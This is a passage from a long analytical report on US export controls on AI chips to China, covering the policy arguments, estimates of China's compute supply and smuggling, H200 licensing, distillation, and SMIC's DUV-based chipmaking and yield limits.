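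Since 2024 Washington has restricted sales of the H20 and large-scale rental abroad, two of the routes that Gupta and colleagues described. Their point about software has held up better. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese AI research shifted towards methods that save computing power after the first controls. They also counted how often developers copied open language-model projects to modify them. Around major US policy changes, the rate rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

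The timing fits the idea that restrictions push Chinese developers towards models they can download and run themselves, but it does not establish the cause, and Jin and colleagues report only an association. Chinese policy already favoured open-source software before the chip controls began, and interest in language models was growing quickly anyway.

### Sell chips that are a generation behind

One position is that if bans strengthen Chinese suppliers, the United States should compete with them by selling chips to China. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) takes this position and argues that such sales can help keep the United States ahead in AI. The best-known advocate of this view is Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a financial interest in it.

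Huang argues that China will have AI chips whatever Washington does. In his view, a ban gives Huawei a home market without its strongest competitor, and Huawei can use the experience and profits to sell abroad. In a statement to Congress on December 1, 2026, reported in IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*, he compared this to 5G mobile networks, where he believes the United States ceded leadership to China. He also argues that if other countries build their AI on American chips, American companies earn the money and Washington has more say over technical standards. Huang accepts that national security must set limits and that American customers should get the best chips first.

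The dependence would come largely from software. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA software, and a company with years of CUDA code has to rewrite and retest much of it to switch to Huawei's chips. Each year of Nvidia sales makes that switch more expensive. In an interview covered by Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, Huang also said that foreign sales bring revenue, taxes and jobs to the United States. Supporters can add that the revenue helps pay for research into the next generation of chips, but China's contribution has been small. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, licensed sales to China were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

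President Trump's version depends more on the age of the chips. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ ανοίγει τον δρόμο της Nvidia προς την Κίνα*, when he approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, he complained that the Biden administration had made American companies spend billions on weakened products that nobody wanted. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* says officials had reportedly concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's push for self-sufficiency without giving up the American lead. That approach is close to the "couple of generations" standard that Sullivan had rejected.

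Trump gave much the same reason on November 20, 2026, in remarks quoted in The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China*. He said he wanted China to get only older chips and did not mind if it got none. If America refused to sell, he added, "they'll make them themselves". He also told Fox News that Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once Nvidia had something better. Huang had asked for more. In December 2025 he told reporters that American companies could not sell China degraded chips because "They won't accept that", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

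The Trump administration is divided. In November 2026 the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured lighter limits on data centres abroad, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted much stricter ones. Trump's advisers said his view changed from day to day.

Opponents of chip sales doubt that China can be made dependent on them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China would develop its own chips in any case. Its industry would need many years to do so, and American sales would give it "a big boost during that time", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang's own claims are also hard to reconcile. In May 2026 he said that China already had "all the chips they need".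 If so, sales would do little harm, but China would also have little reason to become dependent on them.

Making China dependent on US chips also requires Beijing to approve the purchases, which it has done only reluctantly. As of May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any. Trump said that China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. Some sales followed, but in November hundreds of thousands of H200s were still in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. On November 17 Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China. Sales have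 never been large and steady enough to show whether the policy creates dependence.

### The restrictions endanger peace

A fourth group of critics worries that the restrictions could put Taiwan at greater risk. Many people have long believed that a "silicon shield" protects the island, because the world, including China, needs Taiwan's chips so badly that China would hesitate to start a war that could stop production. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) describes two ways export controls could weaken that protection.

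One position is that the restrictions give China less reason to avoid a war over Taiwan. Once the controls have cut China off from Taiwan's best chips, it would lose less if a war destroyed the factories.

The other is fear of permanent inferiority. American AI companies also depend on Taiwan, and many people in Washington describe advanced AI as a source of decisive power. If Chinese leaders came to agree, and thought they could never catch up, they might see an attack on Taiwan as a way to stop American progress and take the island. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think this temptation would be strongest before TSMC's American factories can operate without Taiwan, which they do not expect until at least 2030. They also say politics will remain the main influence on Beijing's decision.

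Someone can accept this danger and still support the controls. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026), one of the same two analysts, calls relaxing the chip controls the most worrying part of Trump's technology policy towards China.

One of the two dangers can also grow as the other shrinks. If China learns to make its own advanced chips, it has less reason to fear falling behind but even less to lose in Taiwan. Selling China chips made in Taiwan, as Huang and Trump propose, might reduce both dangers, but only if Beijing allows the imports and trusts the supply to last.

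### Beijing's account

The Chinese government says the restrictions are meant to hold the country back and that national security is an excuse. On November 17, 2026, the day after BIS released its rule on remote access, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Beijing uses "long-arm jurisdiction" to mean applying American law to other countries' business. Guo said that Washington was suppressing China's high-tech industries and interfering in its trade with third countries, according to *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, an article in the state-run Global Times. In June, the Commerce Ministry's spokeswoman had made similar complaints and told Washington to drop its "discriminatory measures", according to People's Daily Online's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor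 industrial, supply* (2026).

The ministry reacted more angrily in May 2025, after BIS warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's Ascend chips. It accused the United States of interfering with Chinese companies' use of Chinese chips inside China and called American policy "bullying", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Jensen Huang says U.S. chip restrictions have cut Nvidia's China market share*.

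Beijing's response is to pursue self-reliance, whatever Washington does next. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China should build AI hardware and software that it fully controls. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, quotes a Chinese industry analyst, Xiang Ligang, who calls the switch to domestic chips unstoppable "whether the US tightens or eases" its controls. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* reports that when a reporter asked on November 23 whether China was negotiating to buy the older chips that Trump had offered, Guo said only that China had already made its position clear.

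China can buy American chips while it works toward self-reliance. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, has said that the purpose of importing is "to catch up better". The House Select Committee on the CCP cites his remark as proof that sales help China's own industry, and it is evidence against the hope that sales would slow China's push for independence.

These public statements deserve some skepticism, because Beijing wants Washington to believe that controls are pointless, whether or not they are. Beijing's refusal to readily approve chips that Chinese companies had tried to buy is better evidence, because it was giving up computing power to protect domestic suppliers.

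### Where the positions part

Part of the disagreement is about how long the contest with China will last. If AI becomes decisive within a few years, delaying China may be worthwhile even if the restrictions make Huawei stronger later. The delay is harder to justify if the contest lasts decades. Most of the remaining disagreement is about four factual questions.

- **How much computing power has China lost?** The case for tightening needs the loss to be large, and needs smuggling, rental and licensed sales not to have made up for it. Huang's remark that China has all the chips it needs implies that the loss is small.
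- **Can China replace what it has lost?** The Institute for Progress's argument against selling the H200 holds only while Chinese factories fall short of demand. The CSIS authors think that the advantage from the controls may not last, and Huang warns that Huawei will soon be competing around the world.
- **Did the restrictions cause the growth in mature chips, or did it merely happen at the same time?** The CSIS authors give the controls much of the credit. McGuire blames the gaps in them, which let China buy the tools for new mature factories. It is also possible that Beijing's plans and subsidies would have produced most of the growth anyway.
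- **Does any of this affect Beijing's decision on Taiwan?** China claimed the island long before anyone made advanced chips there. For the restrictions to endanger peace, the loss of those chips, or the fear of American AI, would have to matter enough to change a decision that Chinese leaders would otherwise make on political and military grounds.

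## How much AI computing power the restrictions have cost China

The restrictions have deprived China of the difference between the AI computing power it has and what it would have had without them. Researchers have to estimate both amounts because neither is public in a form outsiders can check. Their central estimates of what China has range from 2.8 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026 to 4.6 million that autumn. What it would have had is harder to estimate because Chinese companies have less money to spend than American ones and Beijing has turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell.

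### How much China has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, published two counts on consecutive days in April 2026. One, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, added up the chips China had bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented abroad. It estimated the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that the true figure lay between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. That was about 14% of the roughly 20 million in the world.

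The other, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, started from what Chinese companies and agencies do with AI. Running chatbots, business software, video generators, recommendation feeds and surveillance would keep about 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Chips in service are busy only about 55% of the time, so the work needs 431,000 of them. For training, ChinaTalk took the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised the figure to allow for underreporting, and extended it to the country's other laboratories. That came to about 298 million hours a year, or 128,000 chips. The last step assumed that only a fifth of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, because many are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

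(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The match between the two counts is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the one-fifth figure is a guess based on conversations with people in the field. Using 30% instead would lower the estimate to 1.9 million, and using 10% would raise it to 5.6 million. The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice, since the 431,000 figure already includes chips that are idle 45% of the time. Dividing only the chips in use, about 270,000, by one-fifth would give 1.4 million.

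ChinaTalk's supply count has better support. It is roughly 1.8 million without rented chips, and Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, which also exclude rentals, imply about 2 million. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took much of its sales data from Epoch AI.

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that opposed selling the H200, put China's total at 4.6 million and forecast 8.8 million for 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article based on a South China Morning Post report, says the figures include Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggling and rental. Most of the difference from ChinaTalk's total is probably because ChinaTalk counted chips that China had obtained by about the end of 2025, and Chinese companies kept buying, building and renting through 2026. ChinaTalk's own estimate has risen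 too. In November it put rented chips at about a fifth of China's supply and the rented clusters large enough for frontier training at 1.2 million H100-equivalents. These figures imply a total of about 6 million, though ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

Chinese officials put the country's AI computing power at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian report from a Chinese computing conference. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.) That equals about 2.6 million H100s if the officials meant 16-bit arithmetic, and half as many if they meant 8-bit. The figure is hard to compare with American ones. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that the United States publishes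 no national total because private companies own most of its AI infrastructure and measure it in different ways.

### Where it comes from

The table divides the two American estimates by source, in H100-equivalents. Several entries are approximate because they come from published shares of a total.

| Source | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Institute for Progress, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
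| Smuggled | 0.45 million | 0.9 million |
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.4 million | 2.7 million |

Legal imports are the best-documented part, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. ChinaTalk estimates these imports at about 460,000 H100-equivalents up to early 2026. Nearly half of that comes from about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s, though this understates their usefulness for running models. ChinaTalk's list leaves out graphics cards, which people normally buy for games and design work. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Chinese companies bought more than a million of these cards for AI in 2026, and the cards fell just under the export limits.

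Chinese-made chips provide a large part of China's stock of AI computing power, but Chinese chipmakers add much less each year than Nvidia does worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Rented chips are more important than they would appear from their share of China's total computing power, because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips and include Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In November ChinaTalk estimated that they provide a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips, which the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled.

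Most of this capacity is in a small part of Southeast Asia. Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at data centres linked to Chinese tenants. Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If the rented total was 1.2 million in November, it must have been well below a million at the start of the year, so ChinaTalk's April figure was probably too high. Data-centre companies seldom name their customers, so the range of possible totals is wide. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available for customers of any nationality to rent.

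### Smuggling

No one keeps a record of smuggled chips, so every estimate starts from the known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI estimated how much computing power was smuggled into China using evidence from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. It considered detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible and chose a central value of about a quarter, partly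 by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers that reporters had found by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000. It then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the export side. (The combined median is closer to the higher figure because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging them pulls the middle upwards.)

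The same chips can appear in both an indictment and a market report, so the two halves overlap and their agreement is only modest support. But other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is lower mainly because ChinaTalk assumed that fewer of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

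Smuggled chips made up about a fifth of China's supply in late 2026, according to IFP figures in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. That would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Enforcement seems to affect smuggling. 80,000 Hours reports that China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia and the Malaysian government began requiring export permits. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries.

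### The H200s that Washington approved

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved licences to send nearly 900,000 AI chips to China. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* distinguishes this number from the number delivered. The approved total was close to the January rule's maximum, which IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) calculates to be between 787,000 and one million H200s.

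Chinese companies wanted more than that. By January they had reportedly ordered over two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia made roughly 250,000 more, then stopped in early March to wait for Beijing's approval. It used the factory capacity for its next generation of chips instead. Later that month Huang said production would restart.

Beijing was the obstacle to H200 sales. In January Chinese customs officers received instructions to block the chips, according to the newsletter AI Central. Officials also told companies to reserve their Nvidia purchases for data centres abroad, but the American licences required the chips to stay in China, so companies could not comply with both. In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

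Some sales followed later in the year, but so many H200s were still held in Hong Kong in November that deliveries to the mainland were probably far below the number licensed. Beijing could quickly ease a shortage by letting those chips in.

Chinese companies had also tried to get H200s for their own sites outside China. A House disclosure on November 19 showed that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million of them for Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without approving or denying them. According to ChinaTalk, approval would have added about as much computing power as China was renting in total.

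### Whether American sales add to China's total

In December 2025 the Institute for Progress modelled the effect of selling H200 chips to China. It assumed that Chinese factories could not meet demand, which was central to its argument against the sales. It estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power made in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how much China bought and how much American companies used 4-bit arithmetic, which only newer chips support.

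These ratios cover one year's production, which makes the effect look larger than it would against all the chips China already owns. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, has a similar problem. It says that 890,000 H200s would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of about 350,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to a year's domestic output and far below the country's whole stock. Measured against the Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million, the same chips would add about 19%.

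Selling H200s to China could also leave American companies with less computing power. The H200 uses the same kind of memory stack as Nvidia's newer B200, and memory suppliers had sold all they could make in 2026. IFP calculates that making 100,000 new H200s for China could delay 75,000 B200s for other customers, who would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. IFP found only weak evidence that American buyers would lose out if Nvidia sold China the H200s already in its warehouse.

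Huang says China already has the chips it needs, even for frontier AI. In a podcast interview discussed in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he said that China makes most of the world's ordinary chips and that "AI is a parallel computing problem", so China can make up for weaker processors by using four or ten times as many.

In principle, China can make up for slower chips by using more of them, and Huawei does build large systems this way. But with under 4% of Nvidia's output, Huawei has too few chips to do this at anything like the American scale. Its AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

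Chinese companies' behavior in 2026 also points to a shortage. With few H200s arriving, they bought millions of graphics cards and rented hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents in Southeast Asia. They would have had much less reason to do either if Huawei could have supplied them. H200 sales would therefore have taken little business from Huawei that year. They would probably have replaced some rented and smuggled Nvidia chips, so China's net gain would have been smaller than the number of chips sold. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Beijing kept H200s out to build up its own industry. That makes sense if Beijing expects Chinese chips to meet much more of the demand in a few years.

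### A rough estimate of the loss

Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s, according to Epoch AI, and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. Early in 2026, Nvidia was reportedly offering them H200s at $27,000 each. At that price, the same money would have bought about 670,000 H200s, with three times the total arithmetic performance of the H20s. So the 2023 rule deprived China of about 450,000 H100-equivalents on H20 purchases alone.

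Unfilled orders suggest a larger loss, though they may overstate it. Washington licensed fewer than half of the two million H200s that Chinese companies wanted, and BIS returned the applications for another 1.12 million abroad. Some of these requests may have overlapped, and buyers often order more than they need during a shortage. At $27,000 each, two million H200s would also have cost $54 billion. That is more than half of the roughly $102 billion that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs projection cited in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026).

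Together, these figures suggest that the American restrictions have deprived China of roughly one to three million H100-equivalents, compared with the 4.6 million it has. The estimate leaves out the licensed H200s that Beijing kept out and the Blackwells that Chinese companies would have preferred if they could have bought them freely.

Lower spending by Chinese companies explains much of the remaining gap with the United States. The same projection puts spending by the five largest American technology companies at $764 billion, over seven times that of the four Chinese companies. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as export controls. The two causes are hard to separate, since a company that can't buy the chips it wants has less reason to raise money for them.

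### Why a 16-fold advantage yields a six-month lead

The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad, according to IFP. Yet IFP puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

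Part of the explanation is that models improve with each multiplication of computing power, and the computing power behind frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, American laboratories were using a sixteenth of today's amount about 21 months ago. Methods have improved since then, so a Chinese laboratory can now do more with that amount than an American one could at the time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how IFP used the past relation between computing power and performance to estimate that a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of about 13 months.

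Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time:

lead in months = 3.25 × number of doublings

IFP attributes the other six and a half months to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts problems and learns from the results, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A competitor that trains on the finished answers gets much of the benefit without running the attempts itself. The American company's servers also generate those answers, which frees the Chinese company's chips for other uses, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out. 80,000 Hours compares the gain to having four times as many chips. That fits the formula, since a 16-fold disadvantage becomes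 a fourfold one, or two doublings, and the lead shrinks to 6.5 months.

IFP's calculation is more precise than the evidence behind it, which comes from a few published experiments, including some by DeepSeek. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's best model. That shows distillation works, but it is weak evidence of how much a frontier model gains. The evidence that distillation is widespread is stronger. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, and Moonshot credits the gains in its Kimi K3 model to design changes. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers save even more time by following the leaders in other ways,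 such as buying training data cheaply some months after American companies paid full price for it.

Other measures give very different estimates of the gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, The Next Web (2026) reports. That figure compares the best American score, 1,503, with the best Chinese score, 1,464, in a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. If the scores work like chess ratings, the American model would win about 56% of the time. A percentage difference between such ratings means little because the scale has no natural zero, and everyday questions may not reveal differences that appear in harder work. On a broader index of difficult tests in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

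*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that a gap in months normally measures how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. China could need longer than that to reach today's American level. Comparing release dates also understates the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk adds two months to its own estimate for this reason.

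AI companies also need computing power to run finished models for customers, which comparisons of the best models don't measure. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch AI. Low prices and free models explain part of the gap, but a company short of chips also has to limit how many people can use its products. China can therefore have models nearly as good as the best American ones and still be able to run far less AI.

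### What the November 2026 rule could add

The rule on remote access targets the part of China's computing supply most useful for training frontier models. ChinaTalk modelled how much the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of computing power, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. By the end of 2028, the delay would grow by a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops. If the rule stopped half of it, the delay would be five or six months.

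The rule's effect will depend on which licences BIS grants, how much computing power Chinese companies can still rent undetected, and how BIS interprets the exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of this company's computing there was for ranking videos, a large part of the rented capacity would be exempt.

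A delay in computing power does not cause an equal delay in models. If China lost every rented cluster today, it would lose about a third of its frontier-capable computing power, and the American advantage would grow from 16-fold to 24-fold. By IFP's conversion, that would add about two months to the American lead in models. The effect could grow, because IFP's forecast for 2027 was that rented computing power would rise from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That increase made up more than 40% of all the growth IFP expected.

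Chinese companies reported problems within days of the rule's publication. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but by November 26 the model was behind schedule. A person familiar with the matter said the rule could push the release into early 2027 or later, Lin reports. Someone familiar with Moonshot said that losing all its overseas computing power could stretch the time between major releases from about six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage could get worse over the next two years, and the company expects to train more of its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

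These reports fit the predictions, but they are early. When Zhipu missed its date, the licence deadline for existing data centres was still months away, so much of the rented capacity may have been available. American companies had also been cracking down on distillation since the autumn. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects measures against distillation to affect minor updates first, and the rental limits to affect the large training runs behind new flagship models.

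The loss will affect some companies more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and can pay for new chips with money from their other businesses. Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax are unprofitable and need regular releases to attract investors. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people who spoke to Hindustan Times. They said success would show that Chinese chips can handle large-scale frontier training.

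## Whether China can make its own AI chips

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend line, but depends on SMIC for the logic dies and on other companies for memory and packaging. A shortage of any of these limits the number of finished chips. In 2026 memory was the scarcest part. Foundry capacity was also tight and could become the main limit if memory supply improves.

### Printing 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV

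SMIC has only DUV lithography machines, not the more advanced EUV ones. DUV machines cannot directly print the finest lines on a modern chip. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip to see how SMIC manages without EUV. A DUV machine can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. On N+3, SMIC's densest process, the transistor fins are about 32 nanometres apart and the closest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart.

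The measurements point to a technique called self-aligned quadruple patterning. For the fins, it works like this:

1. The lithography machine prints a row of temporary ridges 128 nanometres apart.
2. Other tools coat the ridges with a thin film, then etch it away everywhere except on the ridges' sides.
3. Removing the ridges leaves two thin walls where each one stood, so the walls are 64 nanometres apart.
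4. The factory treats the walls as new ridges and repeats the process, which leaves lines 32 nanometres apart.

The result is a set of long parallel lines, which the factory needs further exposures to cut into a circuit. TSMC's N6 process has about the same density as SMIC's N+3 (108 million transistors per square millimetre against 113 million), but its tightest wires need only double patterning. SMIC therefore needs more steps to reach a similar density.

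The extra work slows production. JPMorgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. A long cycle also slows improvement, because engineers wait longer to find out whether a change has raised the yield.

It is less clear how much this adds to the price. Chip engineers cited by Asia Times said making 5-nanometre chips with DUV could cost several times as much as with EUV. SemiWiki, a chip industry site, argues that two DUV exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure and use half the energy. Both can be right. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* points out that TSMC and Intel each made 7-nanometre chips without EUV, so DUV is a reasonable choice at that level. But costs rise as quadruple patterning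 spreads to more layers and fewer of the chips work. SMIC's yields are getting worse as it moves to quadruple patterning, according to Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026).

SMIC can probably make its chips somewhat denser. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of the process TSMC used to make Huawei's phone chips in 2020. But N+4 would need quadruple patterning on at least one more layer of wiring.

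A good process also needs to be power-efficient, not just dense. Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that difference comes from Apple's design, but much of it comes from TSMC's newer processes, which run at lower voltages. An AI data centre with thousands of less efficient chips spends more on electricity for the same work.

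### Why Huawei shrank its dies

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950, which replaced it in 2026, has two of about 400. Smaller dies have less room for arithmetic units, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank them to improve yield. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

The yield formula shows how much a smaller die helps. SMIC does not publish its defect rate, so take 0.2 defects per square centimetre as an illustration:

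665 mm² die: Y = e^(−0.2 × 6.65) = e^(−1.33) ≈ 26%

400 mm² die: Y = e^(−0.2 × 4.00) = e^(−0.80) ≈ 45%

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller ones, ignoring the space lost to incomplete dies at the edge. About 28 of the larger dies would work, enough for 14 chips, compared with 79 of the smaller ones, enough for nearly 40. The advantage of smaller dies grows as the defect rate rises. At the rate in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work.

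### Who gets SMIC's wafers

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes differ by more than a factor of two. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, also from SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave what they called a conservative estimate for SMIC at 7 nanometres and below: 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put China's advanced output at under 20,000 wafers a month. Its sources said that SMIC, Hua Hong and several Huawei-linked chipmakers aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years and add another 500,000 by 2030, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). To meet these targets, the chipmakers would have to equip new lines while under export controls.

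Patel and colleagues concluded that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips by the end of 2025. They calculated that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies a month from at most 20,000 wafers, which looks too high for large dies. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 20,000 wafers would give about 560,000 working dies of the 910C's size, or 1.6 million of the 950's. Even the lower figure would be enough for more than three million chips a year, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact yield.

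Huawei may need relatively few wafers for AI. At the same illustrative defect rate, the 1.5 million Ascend processors that Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026 would take roughly 5,000 wafers a month, not counting packaging losses. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones, and 40 million phone chips would take about 9,000 more wafers a month. If Nikkei's figure is right, that leaves a few thousand wafers a month for everyone else.

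Other Chinese companies also want that capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) called SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Cambricon, one of Huawei's rivals, doubled its revenue in the first half of 2026, and its largest customer, ByteDance, had reportedly ordered 200,000 chips in advance.

Patel and colleagues had expected some of SMIC's capacity to be free for AI chips, because other Chinese phone makers could still have their processors made at TSMC. The US rule of November 2026 makes it much harder for those companies to use TSMC. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+3 and its predecessor to Hua Hong on the Chinese government's instructions, which could spread production across both companies. If Hua Hong can make these processes work, restrictions aimed at SMIC alone will achieve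 less.

### Memory

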